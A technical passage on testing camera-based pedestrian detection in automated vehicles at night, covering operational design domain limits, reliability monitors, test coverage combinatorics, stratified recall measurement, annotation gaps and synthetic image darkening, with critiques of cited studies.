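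A limit based on what people can see also depends on whether they look at the road or at a picture. People see little in very dark pictures, so a limit based on pictures would set a lower standard for the detector than the camera makes possible. Such a limit would also be of little use for lidar or thermal cameras.

The rule works better as a minimum. A detector has clearly failed if it can't recognise a pedestrian that a person can. The stopping distance then has to be calculated from the car's speed and brakes. A driver who can see only 10 m ahead is supposed to slow down, and an automated car could do the same. With the same delay and braking, it can stop within 10 m from about 32 km/h.

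### Leaving night out of the operating domain

A carmaker can also exclude night from the ODD. This states the lighting assumption openly, and it may be the honest choice for a system that performs badly in the dark. But excluding night from emergency braking would remove the protection when most pedestrian deaths happen. An automated car with this limit would need a human driver after dark, including on winter evenings.

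The exclusion replaces the assumption that the camera works in the dark with the assumption that the car never drives itself in the dark. The new assumption has to be enforced, because a trip that starts in the afternoon can end after dusk, and a tunnel can be dark at noon.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends choosing assumptions that a system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally, they should be no more restrictive than the guarantee requires, but engineers may have to accept a more restrictive assumption because it is easier to check. For the pedestrian, the least restrictive assumption is that enough light falls on everyone within 28 m. The car can't check this because it can't measure the light on a person it hasn't found. It can more easily check that the sun is up and that it is not in a tunnel, but this assumption also rules out well-lit streets at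 night, where the camera might work.

Each practical check has its own gaps:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and position | dusk and dawn | tunnels, heavy cloud |
| Map | tunnels, roads without street lamps | lamps that have failed |
| Light sensor on the car | darkness around the car | darkness further ahead |
| Camera exposure and gain | an image that is dark overall | a dark figure among bright lamps |

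Habibullah and colleagues report that engineers find it hard to detect when a car has left its ODD. They have to decide what to look for, how to detect it and how accurate the detection has to be.

The check also has to come early enough for the car to respond. Suppose the car can see only 10 m in an unlit tunnel and has to slow from 60 km/h to 32 km/h before it enters. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about 50 m. A light sensor that responds at the tunnel entrance responds too late, so the car needs a map that shows the tunnel or a camera that recognises it from far enough away.

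A failed street lamp is harder to anticipate. If it leaves 40 m of road dark, a car travelling at 60 km/h crosses that stretch in 2.4 seconds. A monitor that averages its readings over several seconds, to avoid reacting to every shadow, might hardly register the change.

The safe response depends on who is available to drive. Under SAE J3016, a Level 3 system can prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. If a handover takes 10 seconds, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 m during it, and the system must keep driving safely throughout. Stopping immediately can also be unsafe, especially in a tunnel.

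### A monitor that learns where the detector fails

A detector may do well on a bright street at night and badly in some daytime scenes, so dividing conditions into day and night is crude. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that learns finer distinctions from the detector's mistakes. They ran YOLOv5x6, a ready-made detector, on images from BDD100K and recorded where it missed objects. For each image, the monitor received the weather, road type and time of day, as well as measures such as brightness and contrast.

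The monitor sorts these conditions into groups, each with a typical example, and learns whether the detector is reliable in each group. It uses fuzzy logic, in which an image can belong to a group to some degree. With o for the conditions in an image and p for the group's typical example, the degree of membership is

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ² reflects how widely the group is spread. An image identical to the example has a membership of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the conditions become less similar.

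After training on 6,127 images, the monitor formed ten groups and rated two as unreliable. One contained very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of city streets under an overcast daytime sky. The researchers wrote an ODD in ISO 34503 format that included night in general but excluded conditions like those in the two groups. An engineer can read and question such a description, which is an advantage over a monitor that gives only a warning.

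The exclusions are single values, such as a brightness of 18.167, rather than ranges, so somebody still has to decide how similar an image must be before the car stops relying on the detector. The ODD also needs a separate monitor to detect when the car leaves it, and Salvi and colleagues assume one exists. In the experiment, the time of day came from the dataset's labels, but a car on the road would have to determine it.

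They then tested the fuzzy monitor on new images that fell within this ODD, alongside several other monitors and one that raised alarms at random. The figures are shares of all images:

| Monitor | Missed object, alarm | Missed object, no alarm | No missed object, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
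| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor raised by far the fewest false alarms, but mainly because it seldom raised any alarm. It caught only about 4% of the images in which the detector had missed something. Salvi and colleagues claim that their monitor improves safety more than other monitors do, but on this measure it came last, behind random alarms.

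In a second test, they counted only misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. These occurred in about 0.5% of images (roughly 11), and the fuzzy monitor caught none. Random alarms caught some, but they were false in 43% of images, which would make a car unusable.

The comparison has a flaw. The first two columns of the table should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector's misses don't depend on which monitor is used. But the totals range from 40% to 47%, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images.

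Salvi and colleagues argue that the safety gain was small because the operational design domain (ODD) already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works reliably. Even within the ODD, though, the detector missed at least one object in about 40% of images. Many of those objects may have been too far away to matter. Still, after the two worst groups were excluded, the detector made frequent mistakes and the monitor rarely flagged them.

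## How assumptions decide which lighting conditions are tested

To measure test coverage, an engineer first lists the conditions to test by choosing attributes of a driving scene, such as weather and road type, and a few values for each. If the requirements assume daylight without stating it, the list can easily leave out lighting too. The tests can then reach 100% coverage without including any night driving.

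### The coverage calculation

Suppose a team tests whether a car detects people who cross ahead of it, and lists six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | daylight; twilight; night with street lamps; night with the car's headlamps only; night with oncoming headlamps | 5 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Road type | city street, residential street, country road, motorway | 4 |
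| Object class | adult on foot, child on foot, cyclist, motorcyclist, wheelchair user | 5 |
| Clothing | dark, pale, reflective | 3 |
| Distance | under 25 m, 25–50 m, 50–100 m | 3 |

These give 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 combinations.

If the team leaves lighting off the list, 720 combinations remain. It can run all 720 in daylight and report 100% coverage, although it has tested only 20% of the 3,600. The other 2,880 don't show up as gaps because coverage is measured only against the list. Repeating a test at night doesn't raise the reported coverage, because that combination already counts as covered.

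Published lists can omit lighting too. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) describes a vehicle's surroundings with four yes/no attributes: whether the vehicle has to pass through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present. An engineer could test all 16 combinations with the lights on.

Adding an attribute with two values, day and night, doubles the short list to 1,440 combinations. The team can still run every night test under street lamps and report 100% coverage, even though it has covered only 40% of the 3,600 combinations and never tested the car on an unlit road at night. This gap is harder to notice because the records contain 720 tests marked "night".

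Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, use the same two values in a sample specification. They divide the test data into fine days (40%), fine nights (30%), rainy days (20%) and rainy nights (10%), and set targets for each. Separate targets prevent good daytime results from offsetting poor ones at night, but good results on lit streets can still offset poor ones on unlit roads. The target for recognising pedestrians is 90% by day and only 85% at night, when vehicles are given priority. The figures are only illustrations, but a lower night-time target is an odd choice when most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

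### Testing combinations

Few teams could stage 3,600 tests on a track. The alternative that needs the fewest tests is to change one condition at a time, so that any change in the result must come from that condition. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does this in a simulator, where a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph.

For the six attributes above, this takes 19 tests, one for the baseline and one for each of the other 18 values. But if the baseline is a person in pale clothes, close to the car in daylight, the team tests dark clothes only by day and the unlit road only with pale clothes, so it never tests dark clothes on an unlit road.

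Pairwise testing closes this gap by including every pair of values from different attributes at least once. The example has 238 such pairs. Lighting and object class alone form 25 pairs, and each test can include only one of them, so the team needs at least 25 tests.

In this example, 25 tests are also enough. The team numbers each attribute's values from 0 and runs one test for each combination of lighting level *a* and object class *b*. To set the other four attributes, it divides a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b by 5 and uses the values numbered by the remainders. Across the 25 tests, each possible pair of numbers then appears exactly once for any two attributes. If an attribute has no value with the required number, the team can use any of its values.

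*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs is enough to find more than 90% of software failures. That percentage may not hold for trained detectors. A fault in ordinary code usually appears every time the same inputs occur together, while a detector may find a dim figure in one image and miss it in the next.

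Pairs can also miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. These three tests cover every pair among dark clothing, an unlit road and long range:

| Lighting | Clothing | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| headlamps only | dark | under 25 m |
| headlamps only | pale | 50–100 m |
| daylight | dark | 50–100 m |

A car could pass all three and still miss someone in dark clothes, far away on an unlit road.

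The 25 tests are likely to have such an omission because they include each pairing of lighting and object class exactly once. Only one test has an adult pedestrian on a road lit by headlamps alone, and it can cover only one of the nine combinations of clothing and distance.

Testing larger combinations gives a stronger guarantee but soon becomes expensive:

| Values combined | Minimum number of tests |
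|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 3,600 |

The adult in dark clothes at long range on the unlit road is a combination of four values, so guaranteeing that it is covered takes at least 400 tests. An engineer who suspects that this case is dangerous can add it to the 25 tests. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a more formal version of this idea, k-projection coverage, which uses expert knowledge to keep the number of combinations manageable.

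Some combinations are also impossible or absurd, such as a wheelchair user on a motorway. *ComOpT* (2021) presents a tool that lets engineers rule these out and suggests the tests that add the most coverage. In simulation, it found situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software hit pedestrians who were crossing. But such tools can only combine attributes that are on the list, so if lighting is missing, even a test of every possible combination can take place entirely in daylight.

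### Adding faults in the camera

The same method can cover the state of the camera as well as the scene. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a published list of 30 "noise factors" that can degrade a car camera, such as a scratched lens, a loose mounting or low light. It proposes three steps.

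Experts first select the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and give each a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". They also note which factors tend to occur together. The sample table has 22 factors in five groups.

The engineers then list the combinations of states within each group, leaving out those that make no sense. This gives 72 combinations for manufacturing differences, 36 for ageing, 108 for use, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with the rest of the car.

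Finally, each combination becomes part of a requirement. For example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 m ahead under all the conditions in row 1 of the table, which describes an undamaged camera. Another row would give the same requirement for a camera with a scratched lens. This keeps the accuracy figure and its conditions together, unlike in the AMLAS examples.

Low light has just two states in the table, "normal" and "high". Twilight, a lit street and an unlit road would all fall under the same state. The tables also combine factors only within a group, and low light is in a different group from scratches and windscreen distortion. No row therefore describes a scratched lens at night, when scattered light from oncoming headlamps can hide a pedestrian. Combining all five groups would add such rows but produce about 80 million combinations.

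Shahbeigi and colleagues present this as a position paper and do not test a detector. They use the experts' judgements only as illustrations, and they leave choosing the most important combinations for future work.

### Giving each combination a probability

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds how often each combination occurs, which a list of combinations doesn't show. His method needs three inputs: an ontology (a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties), how often each property value occurs on its own, and rules for how the values depend on one another.

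The rules matter because multiplying the separate frequencies can give the wrong frequency for a combination of conditions. Suppose 40% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, and street lamps are on in 30% of all encounters. If the lamps were independent of the time of day, 28% of encounters would happen at night without lamps (40% × 70%), and 18% would happen in daylight with the lamps on (60% × 30%). If a rule says that lamps are off by day, all the encounters with lamps on must happen at night, which leaves 10% at night without lamps.

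Wiesbrock's algorithm does this for many attributes at once. It searches for probabilities that keep each attribute's separate frequencies and fit the rules as closely as possible. Rules can also be loose, such as that temperature tends to follow the time of day, and a "noise" setting controls how strictly such a rule applies. The algorithm produces a probability for each combination of attribute values, which the engineer can use to draw random test cases.

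The team can then use standard statistics to calculate how many tests it needs. Suppose a detector should fail in at most 1% of cases, and the team expects its true failure rate to be 0.5%. The team needs about 1,600 random tests if it accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a detector that fails in 0.5% of cases and a 20% risk of accepting one that fails in 1%.

Under this method, engineers should also keep splitting a value until the detector fails about equally often throughout each of the resulting conditions. By this rule, "night" is too broad for a detector that finds 75% of pedestrians under street lamps and 15% on unlit roads. But someone has to measure the two rates separately to discover the difference. Wiesbrock concedes that teams can hardly refine a whole model this way, and recommends making it as detailed as possible instead.

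His demonstration models a railway with bends, signals, a station, a wood and two roads that cross the track. He draws random scenes from this model and shows them in a simple simulation with a train and two cars. He has not yet tested a detector this way, and names that as the next step, along with a comparison with conventional methods.

The environmental part of the model includes the season, the time of day and the position of the sun, but not artificial lighting. An engineer who reused it for cars would get a probability for fog on a winter evening but not for an unlit road. The probabilities add up to 100% even when an important attribute is missing.

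### Matching the road or looking for failures

Researchers disagree about whether test data should match the conditions in which people drive. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, allow developers to add difficult cases to the training data but want each condition to appear in the test data as often as it does in operation. Kuwajima and colleagues also want test data to reflect the conditions of use.

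Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested this position on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Test sets that weighted every combination of attributes equally produced a clearly different figure. Sets that matched the frequency of each attribute came closer to the developer's figure, and sets that also modelled how the attributes depend on one another came closer still.

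The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the test images came from the network's own training set and the results were compared only with the developer's figure. It therefore shows only that a sample with the same mix of images as a dataset gives about the same average as the whole dataset. If nearly all the images had been taken in daylight, the results would have matched the developer's figure just as closely, but both would have mainly measured performance in daylight.

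Other researchers deliberately fill their tests with difficult cases. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, argues that validation should aim to find weaknesses and that repeating ordinary scenes wastes time. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues built the driving dataset in *WildDash* (2018) on this principle and labelled the hazards in each image. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) notes that these hazards include underexposure and motion blur, and that the dataset isn't meant to represent a typical mix of road scenes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), found that combination testing can produce harder test sets, though the study used images of handwritten digits.

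The two sides are largely answering different questions. A matching sample estimates how often the detector fails on average, while a sample with extra dark scenes is better at finding where it fails. If someone in dark clothes on an unlit road accounts for 0.5% of encounters, a matching sample of 1,600 includes about eight of them. The sample still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but eight encounters are too few to measure the rate for this case well. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends both random field data and targeted tests.

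One test set can serve both purposes if the team reweights its results:

average recall = Σ (share of pedestrians on the road in each condition × recall in that condition)

Take the detector whose recall is 95% by day, 75% on lit streets at night and 15% on unlit roads. The table compares two tests with 1,000 pedestrians each:

| Condition | Share on the road | Matching test: found | Test with extra night scenes: found |
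|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 855 of 900 | 380 of 400 |
| Night, street lamps | 7.5% | 56 of 75 | 225 of 300 |
| Night, no lamps | 2.5% | 4 of 25 | 45 of 300 |
| All, unweighted | | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| All, reweighted | | 91.5% | 91.5% |

Reweighting converts the 65%, which does not represent real driving, into the right average. The typical error of that average is 1.0 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.8 points in the matching test, but the typical error for unlit roads falls from 7 points to 2.

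A team that wanted the most precise average for its budget would choose a different mix. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, which assigns more tests to conditions that are common or have unpredictable results. In its standard form, this would put only about 38 of the 1,000 pedestrians on unlit roads. (Their printed formula omits the usual square root and would give 53.) A minimum number of tests on unlit roads therefore has to be a separate requirement.

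Reweighting also depends on knowing what share of pedestrians appears in each lighting condition. If 5% appear on unlit roads instead of 2.5%, and the daylight share falls by the same amount, the average drops to 89.5% and the detector fails a 90% requirement it would otherwise pass. The US has no good national data on walking, so a carmaker there may have little basis for choosing between 2.5% and 5%.

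Reweighting can't account for a lighting condition that was never tested, because there is no recall to multiply by that condition's share. If the images are labelled only "night", the team has to relabel them to separate lit streets from unlit roads.

Wiesbrock also wants the required failure rate to apply to each group of people separately. In his example, a detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet barely meets its requirement on average. The same calculation works for lighting. The team limits the model to unlit roads, draws its tests from them and applies the requirement to those results alone.

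### Finding the missing attributes

Hazard analysis can help a team find conditions it hasn't thought of. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method first used in the chemical industry, experts combine each property of a system with guide words such as "no", "less" or "part of" and ask what could go wrong. Zendel and colleagues applied the method to cameras in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed light from its source to the software and combined 52 properties with 17 guide words. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

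The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has more than 100 entries about light sources alone. Several of them match conditions that a list with only "day" and "night" would hide:

| Property of the light | Guide word | Hazard on the checklist | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | no | the sensor receives no light, only noise | unlit roadside beyond the headlamps |
| Number of sources | less | parts of the scene are too faint | widely spaced street lamps |
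| Number of sources | part of | some of the usual lighting is missing | a failed street lamp |
| Position | less (closer to the camera) | only nearby objects are bright enough | a road lit by the car's own headlamps |
| Intensity | as well as | strong and weak lights together exceed the sensor's range | oncoming headlamps |

A team first removes the hazards that don't apply to its system, then checks how many of the rest its dataset includes. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that existing datasets for stereo cameras, which measure depth with two lenses, show mostly standard situations and few hazards.

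The result is again a list that can be incomplete. By 2019, the catalogue had grown to 1,469 entries, according to Kuwajima and colleagues. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* warns that checklists and brainstorming haven't proved particularly effective for automated driving because there are so many situations to consider. It names HAZOP and STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions, as the two most common methods. A team should therefore probably repeat the guide-word exercise for its own car instead of only ticking off entries that others wrote.

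Testers can use incident reports to add conditions that the experts missed. The broken street lamp near the Tempe crash site, for example, is a reason to add "failed lamp" to the lighting values. But these reports are written only after harm has occurred, and investigators can overlook an attribute too.

Engineers can also group the detector's failures and look for what they have in common. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) cites a 2021 method by Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues that does this with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network. An engineer might find a group of missed pedestrians with only their legs lit, and realise that the test list has no attribute for headlamp beams.

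This works only if the dataset contains such images. Wiesbrock and Großmann make the same objection to another method that searches for groups of failures. They argue that it can't reveal weaknesses caused by missing data because it takes the existing data as given.

Kuwajima and colleagues recommend checking whether the data a system receives in operation still resembles its test data. They describe a monitor that records which parts of the network respond during training and raises an alarm when a different pattern appears in operation.

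A simpler check would compare the camera's exposure and gain in the test images with those in images from driving. If cars spend 6% of their time at settings that no test image used, the tests are missing some condition, and engineers can look at the driving images taken at those settings to identify it. The comparison has to use measurements like these rather than labels, because images from unlit roads would be labelled "night" like the others. The check can't show how many people the car missed at those settings. Finding them takes lidar, a human driver's reaction or someone who checks the video.

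### What full coverage cannot prove

A team can't prove that it has found every relevant attribute, even if it has. Coverage also counts the tests the team ran, whether or not the car passed them.

A pass in one test is weak evidence about the rest of the condition it represents. A test with a pedestrian at 51 m counts as covering the whole band from 50 to 100 m, although a pedestrian at 100 m receives about a quarter as much headlamp light. Hoss and colleagues also point out that neural networks are brittle, so a small change in the scene can change the result. That makes it hard to argue from a sample of scenarios that a detector works throughout its ODD.

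If the car passes all 3,600 tests, one for each combination, its average failure rate across the combinations is probably below 0.1%. But a detector that fails 60% of the time in two combinations, and never in the others, would still have a 16% chance of passing every test.

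## Measuring performance across lighting with recorded and synthetic images

Even when a test covers every lighting condition, a single average can hide failures in the dark behind good daylight scores. Stratified evaluation prevents this by reporting results separately for each condition. Hoss and colleagues divide a perception test into the criterion a system has to meet, the metric, the scenario and the reference data, which record what was on the road. Reference data are a particular problem at night because the people who label the images can't see everyone in them.

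### Lighting bands and a fixed detector

An engineer first defines lighting bands by the illuminance at a pedestrian's face, measured with a lux meter pointed towards the car. Time-of-day labels are too broad, and some are wrong. Čech (2021), in *Day to Night Image Style Transfer with Light Control*, checked the labels in BDD100K by eye and found 951 errors, about 1.2% of the images. Of the 31,890 images labelled "night", 129 showed daytime, too few to change a night average much. But 237 night images were labelled "daytime", so a detector trained only on images with that label may have seen a few night scenes.

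The engineer then holds constant the detector's weights and confidence threshold, the image processor, and the rules for exposure and gain, so that differences between bands don't come from changed settings. The test uses pedestrians of similar size and clothing at the same distances in every band. The results need to include false alarms as well as recall, because a detector can raise its recall by accepting more doubtful boxes. According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, expects rates for both misses and false alarms as a minimum.

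With 400 pedestrians for each recall figure and 10,000 independent images per band for the false alarms, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Light at face height | Recall, under 25 m | Recall, 25–50 m | Recall, 50–100 m | False alarms per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, over 1,000 lux | 99 ± 1% | 97 ± 2% | 90 ± 3% | 2 ± 1 |
| Night, 2–10 lux | 95 ± 2% | 80 ± 4% | 60 ± 5% | 5 ± 1 |
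| Night, 0.2–2 lux | 80 ± 4% | 40 ± 5% | 10 ± 3% | 9 ± 2 |

Reporting only one recall figure for day and one for night would give 95% and 61%. The 61% doesn't describe any of the night conditions well, and it would change if the team's test included more people on dim streets. The full table also shows where the car can drive safely. A car at 45 mph needs about 39 m to stop, and at that distance the detector finds most people in the brighter night band but fewer than half in the dimmer one.

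With enough data, the engineer can replace the bands with a curve of miss rate *m* against light and distance:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = a − b × ln(lux) + c × ln(distance)

Software fits a, b and c to all the pedestrians at once, so each condition needs fewer pedestrians. But the curve works only if performance changes smoothly, so it would not fit a sudden failure.

The effect of lighting also depends on the object. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports detection rates above 91% by day and above 99% at night, because a flashing light stands out more in the dark. The system stopped detecting the light beyond 60 m.

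Lux is an imperfect measure of light for a camera because it is based on the sensitivity of the human eye. Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, note that lux excludes near-infrared light, which makes up much of natural night light and which many sensors record. Most colour cameras filter out infrared, but they can still produce different pictures under a yellow sodium lamp and a white LED of the same illuminance. Engineers should therefore record the type of lamp as well as the lux level.

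Rueff and colleagues, who work for a French company that makes low-light test equipment, photographed scale models of a city, a forest, countryside and a desert in a light-proof box. They used one bright reference level and five night levels, from about 1 lux (full moon) down to 0.0001 lux (overcast, no moon). A motorised stage repeated the same movement at each level so that the images lined up. The correlation between the night and reference images was 0.99 at the brightest night level, 0.88 at the third, 0.51 at the fourth and 0.23 at the darkest. Most of the drop occurred across the three darkest levels, which a single "night" label would merge. The models had no street lamps or headlamps, and the exact values depend on the camera.

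### How many pedestrians a test needs

If a detector finds a share *p* of *n* independent pedestrians, the usual 95% interval for its recall is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 400 night-time pedestrians and a recall of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is ±4.8 percentage points. If the team divides those pedestrians equally among three distances, the interval for each distance is about ±8 points. Measuring recall to within ±5 points at each of three distances in each of five lighting bands would take about 5,500 pedestrians in total.

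The formula doesn't work when the detector misses nobody, because it gives an interval of zero width. The team can instead work out which miss rates would make that result unlikely. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 independent encounters would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no misses in 300 encounters therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters with no misses.

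Successive video frames don't count as independent encounters, because misses in the dark tend to cluster. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = frames / (1 + (frames per person − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the team films 400 people for 30 frames each and ρ is 0.8. The 12,000 frames are then worth only about 500 independent ones. Treating all 12,000 as independent would give an interval of ±0.9 points, when the real one is ±4.3.

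Different people can also be recorded under the same conditions. If all 400 crossed the same street on one dry evening, the recall measured on them is weak evidence about other streets. A common remedy is to resample whole drives at random, recalculate the recall each time and take the confidence interval from the spread of the results. BDD100K avoids part of the problem because it includes one labelled image from each 40-second clip.

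### Separating darkness from other differences

Night recordings often show different places, traffic and weather from daytime ones. Any of these differences can change a detector's score, so the gap between day and night scores doesn't measure the effect of darkness alone.

Differences between the day and night scenes can make the measured drop in accuracy too large or too small. For example, a detector might find 98% of nearby people and 80% of distant ones by day, but only 80% and 40% at night. Half of the people in the daytime images are nearby, compared with 80% in the night images, which were recorded mostly on narrow city streets. Overall recall is then 89% by day and 72% at night, a gap of 17 points. If half of the people in the night images were nearby too, night recall would be 60% and the gap would be 29 points.

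The size of a person in an image can affect detection accuracy more than the light does. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on AODRaw, a set of raw photographs that includes many traffic scenes, and measured light by the average number of electrons per pixel inside each person's box. mAP stayed between 28% and 35% from the lowest light levels to the highest, but it was 11% for people whose boxes covered less than about 14,500 pixels and 57% for the largest. A night set in which people appear slightly smaller could therefore seem to show an effect of darkness where there is none.

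The strictest comparison uses the same object in the same place by day and at night. Suppose a team does this with 400 pedestrians:

| | Found at night | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by day** | 235 | 145 |
| **Missed by day** | 5 | 15 |

Recall is 95% by day and 60% at night, a gap of 35 points with an interval of ±4.9 points. Two separate groups of 400 would give ±5.3 points, so pairing narrows the interval only slightly. Its main benefit is that differences in place, size and traffic can't explain the gap.

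### The paired images of DarkDriving

*DarkDriving* applies this idea to real driving on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China. A person first drove each route at about 9 mph while the car recorded its position. The car then followed the recorded route by itself, once by day and once at night, using lidar and a detailed map to work out where it was.

Software matched each daytime image to the night image taken nearest to it, and kept the pair if the positions were at most 5 cm apart. This produced 13,811 pairs from 23 pairs of drives. Four people then worked for five hours each to remove pairs that were poorly aligned or showed different moving objects, which left 9,538.

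The other cars in the scene stayed parked in the same places. The researchers varied the lighting in 12 ways, with street lamps on one side, both sides or neither, and with different lights on the parked cars. They labelled 13,184 bounding boxes, all around cars.

They then tested two versions of the YOLOv11 detector on the night images, with and without brightening. The general version had learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other had further training on DarkDriving's daytime images. The scores are AP for cars, with the looser overlap requirement of mAP50:

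| Images given to the detector | General version | With extra daytime training |
|---|---|---|
| Original night images | 31.6% | 16.6% |
| Brightened by SNR-Aware | 36.3% | 55.0% |
| Brightened by five other methods | 16.1–30.9% | 9.3–21.5% |

Extra daytime training roughly halved the detector's score on the original night images, so the detector may have learned to rely on how the field looks in daylight. Brightening the images with SNR-Aware, a network trained on DarkDriving's own pairs, then more than tripled the score.

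That gain probably overstates what brightening can do elsewhere. The researchers split each drive at random into training and test images, so the brightening network had trained on daylight images of the same parked cars from nearly the same viewpoints. On nuScenes, which was recorded on public roads, the network raised the AP of a camera-only 3D detector only from 13.4% to 14.8%, after further training on artificially darkened nuScenes images.

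The results also omit the detectors' scores on the daytime test images, so they don't measure the day-night gap, although the dataset could provide an unusually clean measure of it. The dataset has no labelled pedestrians. Driving slowly to avoid motion blur also removed one of the problems that darkness causes. At 45 mph, the same exposure would blur roadside objects five times as much. The thousands of boxes come from 23 pairs of drives past a small number of cars, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of boxes.

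### People the annotators cannot see

Suppose 100 pedestrians are on a dark road and the annotators can make out 65 of them. If the detector finds 60 of those and none of the others, its measured recall is 92%, but it has missed 40 of the 100 people. If it did find one of the 35 unlabelled pedestrians, the test would count the correct box as a false alarm.

Annotators miss objects even in good light. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports clear omissions in the original labels of standard benchmarks, including Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes. For *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), two people labelled every pixel of the same night images and disagreed on 9.8% of the pixels. A third person settled the disagreements, and the annotators could consult the video when an image was hard to see. These checks catch many errors, but annotators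 will still miss a pedestrian who isn't visible in either the image or the video.

Daytime images can help annotators label stationary objects in night images. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020), annotators first marked the parts of a night image that they couldn't recognise. They then labelled the image again with a daytime picture of the same place beside it. This gives a dark building its correct label and also records that annotators couldn't recognise it from the night image alone. The method doesn't help with pedestrians, who won't be in the same place in both pictures unless the team stages the scene.

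Lidar can show that someone is there when the camera takes the picture. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared vehicles by day and at night, at positions matched to within 15 cm. The median number of lidar points per vehicle differed by no more than 4%. When an object has too few points to tell whether it is a person or a post, an annotator can follow it through the recording until it is close enough to identify, then apply the label to the earlier, darker images.

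Thermal cameras make people easier to recognise, but labels drawn on the thermal image have to be transferred to the visible-light image. If the two cameras are 20 cm apart and have a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person's position differs between the images by 20 pixels at 20 m and by 4 pixels at 100 m. Two thermal cameras side by side can measure the person's distance, which can then be used to calculate the shift.

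*Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) automates the labelling of people in low-light colour images. Software detects people in the thermal images, filters the boxes by confidence and height, and transfers them to the colour images. It discards images with doubtful boxes, including boxes that have high confidence but are too small. This is sensible for training data, but a test set made this way would lose many distant people and overstate recall. For a test set, a person should check the doubtful images instead.

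### Darkening a daytime image

Because labelling night images is difficult and expensive, some datasets use synthetic ones, as the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) explains. Darkening a well-lit picture preserves its labels and lets the engineer choose the light level. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Convert to linear light.** In a raw image, subtract the value that the sensor records in complete darkness and divide by the gain. This gives the number of electrons in each pixel.
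2. **Scale.** To reduce the light to a fraction *r*, keep each electron with probability *r*. The random selection produces the right amount of photon noise for the darker scene.
3. **Add read noise,** at the level measured for that camera.
4. **Reprocess.** Apply the gain that the camera would use in that light, round the values and run the usual image processor.

Ordinary pictures need an extra first step to recover raw values. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) does this by approximately reversing the image processor's colour correction and tone mapping.

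Simple dimming multiplies every pixel by *r*, which scales down the noise along with the signal and leaves the image with far too little noise. For example, a pixel with 1,000 electrons has photon noise of about 32 electrons. Dimming it to 1% gives 10 electrons with noise of 0.32, but a real pixel with 10 electrons has photon noise of about 3.2, ten times as much. A detector that does well on the dimmed image may therefore still fail on a real dark one.

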